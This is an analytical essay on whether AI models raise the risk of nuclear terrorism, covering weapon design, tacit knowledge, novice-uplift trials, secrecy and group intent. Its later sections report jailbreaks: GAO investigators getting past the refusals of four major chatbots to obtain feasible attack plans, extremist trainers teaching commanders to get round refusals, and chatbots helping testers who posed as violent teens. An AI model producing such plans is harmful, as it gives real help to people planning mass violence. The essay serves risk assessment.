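Terrorist groups have rarely had physicists like Dobson and Selden. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of scientists but apparently no nuclear physicist among its original members, and the design papers found in al-Qaeda's camps were crude sketches. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller, 2008) lists recruiting specialised scientists as one of the separate barriers that make an attack so unlikely. An AI model that could do a physicist's work would lower that barrier.

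Allison and Herzog think that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs. They argue that this could happen without anyone building an AI for weapons. Companies want models that are good at mathematics, programming and science because such models sell, and a model trained for drug discovery or office work may also acquire relevant abilities. They write mainly about states, but their argument also applies to a small group, which can use the same commercial products.

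How much risk a wider pool of people adds depends on what else those people lack. The table compares the group in the earlier invented example with two groups that have no physicist. All three have a 1 per cent chance of getting material and a 70 per cent chance of managing transport and delivery.

| Group | Chance at design, without and with AI | Chance at fabrication | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI | Increase, in percentage points |
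|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a physicist | 60%, then 80% | 30% | 0.126% | 0.168% | 0.042 |
| No physicist, but good at fabrication | 5%, then 30% | 30% | 0.0105% | 0.063% | 0.0525 |
| No physicist and poor at fabrication | 5%, then 30% | 5% | 0.00175% | 0.0105% | 0.00875 |

AI makes both groups without a physicist six times as likely to succeed. For the group that is good at fabrication, this adds slightly more risk than the same AI adds for the group with a physicist. For the group that is poor at fabrication, it adds only about a fifth as much. The last case is probably the most common, because a group that can't attract a physicist will usually struggle to attract a metallurgist too. There may be many more weak groups than strong ones. If there were ten for every strong one, AI would add about twice as much risk through the weak groups as through the strong one. This assumes that the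 weak groups would have the same 1 per cent chance of getting material, which most of them probably wouldn't.

The objection is therefore partly valid. The concern is a group that has money, workshop skills and a way to get nuclear material, and lacks only the theory. Few such groups are likely to exist, but a model would help them more than it would have helped the team at Livermore.

### What a model can't confirm

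If a model is to replace an expert, its answers have to be right, and the group has to know that they are right. Missing data, unreliable answers and the lack of a way to test them make this difficult.

Models learn mostly from public text, which leaves out classified design information. But some classified information can still be worked out. The Livermore physicists needed security clearances because American law treats weapon design information as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person used only public sources. A model might therefore be able to derive some of what it has never read.

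Other secrets are measurements. Wellerstein explains that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had adjusted their equations to fit the results of many test explosions. An AI model cannot work out by reasoning measurements that it has not been given. A hacker might steal such data, and Bajema and Zarka warn that it will become more exposed as states digitise their weapons work, but stealing secrets from a state is a different problem from what a chatbot can explain.

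Unreliable answers are a bigger problem for novices than for experts, and Bajema and Zarka expect more false answers where data are scarce, as they are on weapon design. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer. In a weapons laboratory, senior colleagues review each proposal and catch mistakes. A group could ask a second model to review the first one's work, but models trained on much the same text may make the same errors.

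Models that can solve open problems in black hole physics reason much better than those the experts had in mind in 2025, so weakness in physics is no longer a good reason for reassurance. Better reasoning weakens the first limit where the missing knowledge follows from published science, and it weakens the second limit more. If a project depends on 20 separate judgements, a model that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will get all 20 right in about 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy, that rises to about 82 per cent.

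In real projects, though, some mistakes do no harm and others are easy to spot. There is also little public evidence about where current models fall on this scale for nuclear questions, but the large calculation errors in Anthropic's biological and chemical tests suggest that even recent models make serious mistakes. Solving a hard problem in theoretical physics also differs from giving dependable practical advice. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no such check exists for a claim that an untested device will work.

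This third limit has changed least. Allison and Herzog write that simulation can increasingly replace hand calculations and full-scale tests. That is most convincing for a state that can compare its simulations with old test results. A terrorist group has no test results, so its simulation may be precise but wrong. Wellerstein judged in 2012 that nobody could reliably simulate a particular weapon from first principles alone. Computers and models have improved greatly since then, but the group still couldn't check its prediction against an explosion.

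How much this matters depends on how much uncertainty the group will accept. A state wants to know that its weapons will work. A reckless group might use a device it thought had an even chance of working, while a cautious one might refuse to risk its only batch of material on an AI model's prediction that the device would work.

### Crude devices and advanced weapons

Much of the discussion of AI and nuclear design is about weapons that no terrorist group would need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities* says a crude, bulky, low-yield weapon that a truck or ship could carry would be far easier to build than the compact, reliable, high-yield weapons in the American arsenal. As Bunn and Wier argued, a group that needs only one device could give up most of the qualities that states require.

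Smaller devices are much harder to design. Mark and his colleagues thought newcomers would need long study and many experiments before they could trust a small, sophisticated device, and at least one full-scale nuclear test before they could trust one as small and light as a modern weapon. The Livermore design was too big for a missile, though an aeroplane or truck could have carried it. Its designers saw no way to produce a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind in modern arsenals, without testing.

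AI has more to offer in advanced weapon design, where difficult problems remain and the people working on them have secret data, powerful computers and test facilities. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had used AI, supercomputing and 3D printing to take an experimental flight test vehicle called Aires Tide from design to flight much faster and more cheaply than usual. The vehicle is not a warhead, and the announcement doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of the other two technologies. The project does show AI helping an organisation that could build and test its designs.

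Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs, less than countries still developing a weapon, especially if those countries obtain secret data. Allison and Herzog are less sure that established powers have little to gain, and suggest that AI could lead them to new kinds of warhead. Neither forecast has much bearing on a crude device. A terrorist group would have little use for the smaller or more efficient weapons AI might help a state design. It would rely on older, simpler ideas that were public long before AI.

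## Can AI replace the hands-on skill needed to make a device?

A group with a sound design still has to build the device, and part of the skill this takes isn't in any book. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge, explaining that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Polanyi's interest was partly political. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, but if the most important knowledge was personal to researchers, no government could possess it.

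The sociologist Harry Collins showed that when people pass on a skill in person, competence spreads more slowly than published papers do. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without help from one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

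*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter for AI because more text won't help with a skill that nobody can put into words, such as judging by touch when to stop. A model can learn other tacit knowledge once somebody writes it down.

### Skill that lives in people

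*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that states could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons because it depends on tacit knowledge. If states stopped designing and making the weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with that knowledge would die without passing it on. Their successors would still have the diagrams, but would have to reinvent much of the rest. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) makes the loss of such knowledge part of a plan for disarmament that states could not easily reverse.

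The evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff and from the histories of national programmes. The American physicists of 1942 expected the work to be easy once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because there would be so little to do. The first plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had also taken on purifying plutonium, but largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a summary for The Independent that technological skill had proved just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

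The Soviet and British programmes had American secrets and still struggled. A spy, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but the work eventually took many times that number. Britain had an even better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. The British still took five years and could not make an exact copy.

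Pakistan's case is more relevant here. American officials have said that China gave it a tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master it. One official compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee a good cake the first time. Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this seems to have done little to speed up the programme. So a country with both a design and material may still have spent years learning to make the device. But Pakistan wanted a lasting arsenal and had little reason to rush to build a crude device.

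There is also evidence against the argument. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every country known to have tested a nuclear weapon seemed to have succeeded at the first attempt, though most analysts regard North Korea's later first test, in 2006, as a partial failure. The new Livermore laboratory did fail with its first two tests in 1953, but those failures are hard to interpret because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, which suggests that they lacked skill, but were also deliberately trying something new. The length of a national programme is a poor measure of how hard the workshop stage is, because nearly all these states were producing their own material at the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the rest would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

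The interviews also have a weakness, because many weapon designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a motive to stress the kind of judgement that only testing can teach. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that such judgement existed, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have liked to think that software could replace it.

### Does a crude device need less of it?

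Every programme in this history aimed to build an arsenal, and treated its first device as a step towards better ones. States that had spent fortunes on the material also had no reason to skimp on workmanship. They may all have been more careful than a terrorist group would need to be. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this possibility seriously, and concede that they cannot rule out a low-skill route to a crude device.

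Weapon designers have disagreed about whether someone could secretly build a nuclear explosive. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor argued passionately that it was possible, while Teller dismissed as a myth the idea that somebody could do it in a garage. Taylor later co-wrote the five veterans' more cautious account, which warned that the work was "most unlikely to proceed smoothly" without someone with experience of the particular techniques. Nobody is known to have tried, so neither view has been tested.

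Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make early failures more common, raise the cost and cause delay. For state programmes, this is reassuring only because the delay gives other governments time to react. For a terrorist group with one stolen batch of material, an early failure could end the project. So although a crude device demands less skill than a missile warhead, a lack of skill may set back a terrorist group more than a state.

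Fissile metal is a bad material to learn on. Working with it takes skills including metallurgy, chemistry, precise metalworking and radiation safety. It is radioactive and toxic, and mishandling it can set off a chain reaction that would not be a nuclear explosion but could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation. Such accidents killed two Los Alamos physicists in 1945 and 1946, even though their laboratory knew the material better than any other.

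Apprentices in most trades learn by ruining material, but the group would have too little to learn this way, and experience with ordinary metals would only partly carry over. The group also couldn't show doubtful work to an outside expert, or take an injured member to hospital without risking questions.

A group could avoid some of this by recruiting an experienced person who already has the skill, and who might help more in the workshop than any chatbot. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that people can learn some of the skill in the civilian nuclear industry and in other military and industrial trades. In South Africa, foreign cooperation on nuclear power made the country's engineers more competent without directly helping its weapons programme.

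### What a model can pass on

Allison and Herzog are the main advocates of the view that AI can do some of this teaching. They suggest that a language model trained on scientific papers, simulation data and technical manuals may be able to guide less experienced staff through the steps of building a weapon. In their worst case, within a few years models greatly reduce the time a newcomer must spend beside an expert to gain tacit knowledge. They also say that models often have narrow expertise and can be less reliable than human researchers. They offer no experiment in which a model taught anyone a manual skill.

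AI could plausibly replace some of the hands-on skill. Manuals leave out whatever their writers thought too obvious to mention, and a model trained on thousands of them can fill many of the gaps. It can also answer questions when somebody is stuck or comment on a photograph of the work, which is much of what a good supervisor does.

Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can codify what experts know and suggest ways to fix a problem. But based on their interviews and survey, they argue that it can't reproduce an experienced technician's dexterity or ability to improvise when something unexpected happens. They think AI may increase the need for tacit knowledge in some cases, because a team has to learn how to work with it. Their disagreement with Allison and Herzog is partly about timing, since their own list of nuclear trends says that AI combined with robots and 3D printing could help overcome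 the tacit knowledge barrier.

A model also learns largely from published text. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that this text lacks some expertise because people acquire it by doing rather than by reading. The gap should be wider for nuclear weapons than for most sciences, since secrecy laws stop many people with the skill from publishing even the part they could explain.

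Working scientists tend to share these doubts. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study based on interviews, one participant said AI could draft small pieces of an experiment but couldn't plan the whole experiment, because it lacked knowledge of how the laboratory's stations fitted together. Another participant's workplace had considered automating a delicate task but decided that a person was quicker and more reliable. Some of the work was done only once, so it wasn't worth training a machine to do it. The same would largely be true of a terrorist group's work. Still, people who have spent years acquiring a skill may not be the best judges of whether a machine can replace it, so it helps to look at what happens when beginners try.

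### Novices in a biology laboratory

Nobody has published a trial of novices working with fissile metal, and nobody should run one. The nearest controlled evidence is from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but no teacher.

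The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row compares five people with four, which is almost no evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the difference in the third row met it.

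After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate harm as well as a large benefit. The AI group got further overall, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. The models gave good step-by-step instructions, but they often gave the wrong genetic sequences and supplies for the task that needed specific ones, and a beginner could not notice the errors.

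The results are strikingly different for biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on these tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial writes in a METR post (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3, but most still failed at the laboratory work.

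But the trial also gives some support to the view that the barrier is overrated. More than half the participants with neither a mentor nor AI managed to grow cells, which was expected to be difficult for beginners because it relies on skills that students normally learn from a mentor. According to a later analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than the trial implies, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A user may still be unable to follow accurate guidance, but the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

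### How far the result carries over to metal

In the invented example, the group had a 30 per cent chance of fabricating the device and a 0.126 per cent chance of succeeding overall. If AI helped with fabrication as much as it seems to have helped with a typical biology task, the chance of fabrication would rise to about 43 per cent and the overall chance to about 0.18 per cent. Across the estimated range for AI's effect, the overall chance would be between 0.09 and 0.33 per cent. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because there are good reasons to expect metalwork to be different.

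Some of those reasons suggest that AI would help less. The participants could watch films of people doing the same work, but nothing comparable exists for fissile metal. They were safe and didn't have to find their materials or equip a workshop. They also got their test results quickly, whereas a group might not learn about a mistake until it tried to use the device.

They could also keep trying. Suppose a beginner succeeds at a task one time in five and learns nothing between attempts. In ten attempts, he has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI raises his chance on each attempt to 28 per cent, his chance over ten attempts rises only to 96 per cent, because he would probably have succeeded anyway. With a single attempt, his chance rises from 20 to 28 per cent, which is a proportionally much larger gain. Good advice beforehand is therefore worth more to someone who gets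 only one attempt, but tacit knowledge mostly comes from making attempts.

Other differences suggest that AI could help a terrorist group more than it helped the trial's participants. The trial used living cells, which are temperamental, whereas many tradespeople are already skilled with metal. A terrorist group could also work together, which the trial didn't allow, and recruit people for their skills instead of relying on students. The people to worry about are those with a related skill who lack one particular piece of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps, and they would also be better at spotting a wrong answer. There seems to be no published trial of AI with experienced people doing hands-on work, so the best evidence covers inexperienced people, who are the least likely to succeed.

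### What robots change

Machines have replaced tacit knowledge before. Dennis explains that when biologists first began copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the method work. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine, and now people only have to learn how to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call such equipment a "black box", because its owner doesn't need to understand what happens inside.

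They treat Iraq as a test of whether a country can buy a substitute for hands-on skill. Before 1991, Iraq bought advanced equipment from Western companies, obtained relevant software and searched the literature thoroughly. Yet its weapon designers had not settled on a practical design by the time of the Gulf War. Equipment took over some tasks, but the programme still needed skilled people to make the pieces work together, and a shortage of them held back the whole effort.

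A robot controlled by an AI model could be a more general kind of black box, since it might do many tasks instead of one. But robots do best where the work is predictable, as in a car factory.

Car parts are among the easiest objects for a robot to handle. Every copy of a part has the same shape, the robot repeats the same few movements, and engineers can collect as many training examples as they need. If the robot drops a part, a worker can pick it up. An occasional failure may be acceptable in a car factory, but not when the robot is handling someone's only batch of material.

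Laboratory robots are a closer comparison, and they are less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot arm for scientific work. The model can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but its developers tested it on only four tasks at a real bench. They warn that real laboratories add contamination, equipment drift and unforeseen failures, and they call the remaining gap substantial. Work with fissile metal would involve all of these problems at once, and a robot, like a person, couldn't rehearse on the real material.

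A robot could still help a group by working where radiation would injure a member, and it can't inform on anyone. But somebody has to buy it, install it and notice when it goes wrong.

The robot would also need training data. Car makers can film their own production lines, but only the few states that work with fissile metal have recordings of that work, and they keep them secret. Those states have strong reasons to train robots on the recordings, since doing so would protect their staff and preserve skills that are disappearing as older workers retire. But a thief could copy the trained model, and a group with the right robot might then get some of the skill without years of practice.

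## Does AI help with secrecy, transport and delivery?

A group with a finished device would still have to keep it hidden, move it and get it to a target. Terrorists already do similar work for ordinary attacks, so there is more direct evidence of how AI affects these tasks than of how it affects the workshop stage.

### The GAO test

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested whether chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced feasible plans in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November.

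Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April and consulted experts before choosing two scenarios, a home-made bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. In every case the platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

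GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. It judged them viable, but they contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that site visits showed roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls blocking the view of the targets in another.

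GAO says the information wasn't new, but the AI platforms turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time is a real help to a group in hiding. But GAO doesn't describe any team doing the same work without AI, so the time saved seems to be a judgement rather than a measurement.

The test was also small. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tried each platform only once, and GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which result. If their methods worked only half the time, all four attempts would still succeed in one test out of 16. The investigators were also professionals, and GAO accepts that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Google replied that the tests used earlier models. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content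 by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings.

Less determined users may get different results. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a late-2025 test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, and eight of the ten chatbots would help. Only Claude reliably discouraged them. A few months later, GAO's investigators got an attack plan from Claude too, so a model's good record with naive users is weak evidence of how it will respond to a trained group.

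Both GAO scenarios involved attacks with fairly ordinary weapons, so the test didn't show whether a chatbot could help anyone get fissile material.

### What armed groups do with AI

In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, and said the threats were "not well understood". The most detailed evidence so far comes from Nigeria.

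Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both main factions used AI before, during and after attacks to help identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design explosives and review what had gone wrong. One man said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60. He said it had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

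The factions organised their use of chatbots. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to the Islamic State, gave selected commanders laptops and taught them how to get round refusals. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, questioned the chatbots, and turned their answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

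Analysts had thought that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda, so the study is an important correction. But Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members credit AI with stronger explosives and better coordination, though an insurgency that has fought for nearly two decades also learns from experience. The factions' use of AI is still conventional.

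The evidence is also a little old. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. That doesn't quite fit with reports that some of the training sessions took place in 2025. In either year, the fighters were using much weaker models than today's.

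AI is only one of the technologies these groups have adopted. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), which covers a November report by the Institute for Security Studies, describes the faction aligned with the Islamic State as dependent on commercial drones, satellite communications and locally made weapons. This mix makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from chatbots.

A case in Yemen is closer to a weapons programme. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that people in territory held by Houthi rebels had used Claude to try to develop advanced missiles. Their test of a guided rocket failed, and they never fielded a working device. Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI For Missile Guidance* (2026) adds that Anthropic disrupted six operations involving weapons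 development, intelligence and procurement, and banned the accounts. Unlike a group with a single batch of fissile material, the rocket's developers could build another and try again.

Individuals have used chatbots too. ASIS International reports that the man who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months working on his plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates.

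*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the overall effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The known cases fit that description, since AI seems to have made familiar kinds of attack easier. Based on these cases, it is also reasonable to assume that a group planning a nuclear attack would use AI for its everyday planning, and that refusals by AI models wouldn't reliably stop it.

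### A longer plot with more people

A nuclear plot would differ from these attacks mainly in taking longer and needing more specialists. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each member has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of exposing the plot by talking, making a mistake or turning informer.

| Plot | People | Months | Chance of staying secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 4 | 2 | 96% |
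| Ordinary attack, half the people | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Nuclear device | 20 | 24 | 9% |
| Nuclear device, half the people | 10 | 24 | 30% |
| Nuclear device, half the people and half the time | 10 | 12 | 55% |

An ordinary plot is so small and short that reducing its membership barely changes its chance of staying secret. A nuclear plot on this scale would probably fail through exposure alone, so replacing half its members with AI would more than triple its chance of staying secret. Apart from helping with the search for material, this may be the most valuable thing AI could do for a group.

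AI probably could not replace half the team, though. It could take over much of the reading, translation and planning, but the group would still need people with workshop skills and people to move things. In Nigeria, the use of AI brought in more people, including foreign trainers and the members of the new units. Those units saw the questions commanders sent them, so a defector from such a unit in a nuclear plot could tell the police a great deal.

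An AI company may also expose the plot. Anthropic noticed the users in Yemen, and Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI's claim that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. If the company had a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing the group and alerting the police, the smaller nuclear team's chance of staying secret for two years would fall from 30 per cent to 9 per cent, the same as before AI replaced ten of its members.

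Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and it may be much lower. In Las Vegas the chat logs helped investigators only after the explosion. When the Boko Haram factions' accounts were blocked, they moved to others. A group could also avoid the companies by using an open-weight model, but a computer seized by police might still contain the conversations.

Relying on AI could also lead the group into mistakes. GAO's investigators found the misplaced roads and high walls by visiting the sites, but a real group that did the same would risk attracting attention. Boko Haram could try AI's advice in one attack and adjust it for the next, whereas a nuclear group would probably get only one attempt at delivery. Some errors would matter less, however, because a nuclear explosion would devastate such a large area that the group would have little use for the detailed targeting advice the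 chatbots gave GAO.

### Detectors, intelligence and search teams

The National Academies call it "problematic" to move a nuclear device a long distance to an American target, partly because terrorists would probably want to keep complete control of it. Governments can also use radiation detectors, intelligence work and emergency search teams to find it.

An HSToday essay with figures from about 2021 gives an idea of the scale of efforts to detect smuggled nuclear material. The United States had given detection equipment, training and technical help to more than 60 countries and distributed about 57,000 detectors at home, from fixed portals that scan cargo at ports of entry to mobile and handheld devices. Authorities worldwide had intercepted weapons-usable material about two dozen times since the 1990s. The number of detectors doesn't show what share of smuggled material they would find,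 and no detector can find material that never passes near it.

Intelligence agencies watch for the people and money behind a plot. After 2001 the United States built a global system to monitor terrorists' communications, finances and training, and targeted their bomb-makers and logistics specialists as well as their leaders. The essay credits this work with limiting terrorists to simpler attacks. That is plausible but hard to prove, since Mueller would say there have been no nuclear attacks because they are difficult to carry out.

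If a warning comes, search teams try to find the device. Teams in more than a dozen major American cities can examine a suspected device and act to make it safe, and the Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team looks for unusual radiation at events such as presidential inaugurations. In October 2001 the CIA's director told the president that, according to a source code-named Dragonfire, al-Qaeda had smuggled a nuclear device into the country and planned to set it off in New York. Energy Department scientists quietly searched the city until the CIA learned that the report was wrong. Without a tip naming the city, search teams would have far more ground to cover.

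These capabilities may have changed since the essay appeared. In 2024 the National Academies found that the strategic focus on international terrorism was waning, and recommended a budget review to make sure competition with other great powers didn't draw too much money from counterterrorism.

AI can also help the officials trying to detect nuclear material. Radiation detectors also respond to harmless sources, including some medical patients and ordinary goods. If each of the 57,000 American detectors gave one innocent alarm a month, officials would have about 1,900 alarms a day to resolve. If software trained to recognise harmless patterns of radiation could clear nine in ten, about 190 would remain. But the software would have to avoid clearing a real threat, and with only about two dozen seizures in three decades, developers would have to train it largely on simulations and staged tests.

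Intelligence agencies can use language models to translate and sort messages, or to connect a suspicious purchase with a journey. Much the same abilities help a terrorist group plan. Agencies have far more private data, but they have to search through millions of innocent people's records, whereas the group only has to manage its own affairs.

### Before and after material goes missing

Help with transport and delivery hardly matters until a group has fissile material, because before then it has nothing to transport. In the earlier invented example, perfect help with these steps raised the overall chance of success from 0.126 to 0.18 per cent, a gain of about 0.05 percentage points. If the group already has the material, the same help raises its chance from 12.6 to 18 per cent, a gain of 5.4 points, which is a hundred times as large.

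Help with secrecy matters earlier than help with transport, because a group has to stay hidden while it tries to recruit an insider or negotiates with a seller. If AI reduces the number of people who know about the plot, the group may have more time to look for material before the police find out. That could raise the 1 per cent chance of getting material, which better transport couldn't do.

Speed would matter more after a theft. Suppose the group needs 12 months to finish and deliver a device, and a police search has a 10 per cent chance of finding the group each month. The group then has a 28 per cent chance of avoiding discovery for long enough. If AI cuts the work to six months, that chance rises to 53 per cent. AI probably couldn't save that much time if most of the work was in the workshop, but it might if the group still had to settle on a design and plan the journey.

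The search can't start until somebody notices that material is missing. If the site's operator takes six months to discover the loss, a group that needs 12 months has to survive only six months of searching, so its chance is again 53 per cent. In this example, that delay helps the group as much as an AI system that halves its work.

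## Would AI make a group more likely to choose a nuclear device?

Better odds of success matter only if a group decides to try. Bajema and Zarka argue that most writing on AI and weapons of mass destruction focuses on capability, meaning what a group could do with AI, and pays much less attention to intent, meaning what the group would choose to do. A leader willing to kill thousands of people may still see no reason to spend years on a bomb that might not work.

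### Familiar weapons

Bajema and Zarka point out that groups compare such weapons with conventional ones, which are usually easier to get, use and control. The experts they interviewed often complained that risk analysts credit terrorists with more originality than they have shown. Their main example is biology, where the information needed to cause harm has become easier to find over three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone from interest to action.

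According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A new type of bomb that fails to explode embarrasses the group and wastes scarce resources, and long experiments give the police more chances to notice.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) draws on two published checklists of qualities that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as being cheap, simple, reliable, easy to obtain and easy to hide. Nobody has properly tested either checklist, but an improvised nuclear device would fail nearly every item except destructiveness. AI might make the device a little simpler, but it wouldn't make it cheap, reliable or easy to obtain.

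Glazzard and colleagues also think that past alarms were overblown. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists went back to using knives and vehicles as weapons.

These arguments describe the typical group, but the nuclear danger comes from a very unusual one. Terrorists carry out thousands of attacks a year, so a nuclear explosion would barely change the 80 per cent figure. Intent also depends partly on capability, because a leader who thinks a bomb is impossible won't plan to build one. If AI made a bomb look feasible, some groups that now lack the intent might develop it. The published literature on nuclear physics has grown for decades without a rush of groups trying to build bombs, which is some evidence against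 this. But the literature didn't make fissile material any easier to get, so a sensible leader would have dismissed the idea anyway.

Sceptics have already underestimated how readily groups would adopt AI. Boko Haram had been using generative AI for years, according to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), when Glazzard and colleagues cited a terrorism scholar's observation in May 2026 that jihadists did not seem to be using it. But Boko Haram was fighting the same kind of war as before, so the sceptics may still be right that AI would not change a group's choice of weapon.

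### Renewed interest among extremists

In his August 2025 assessment for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Roecker reports a resurgence of ideological groups interested in weapons of mass destruction. He worries most about "accelerationists", who want to cause society to collapse. One such group, the now-disbanded Atomwaffen Division in the United States, expressed interest in getting nuclear weapons for this purpose. Roecker says that members were arrested over a plan to destroy a nuclear power plant in Florida, and that the group tried to recruit people from the military and government.

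The Order of Nine Angles, which Ethan Melzer followed, has an estimated several thousand members worldwide and admires both Hitler and bin Laden. Melzer leaked details of a base that housed American nuclear weapons, but he aimed to get many of his fellow soldiers killed. Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, devoted dozens of pages of his 1,500-page manifesto to nuclear terrorism.

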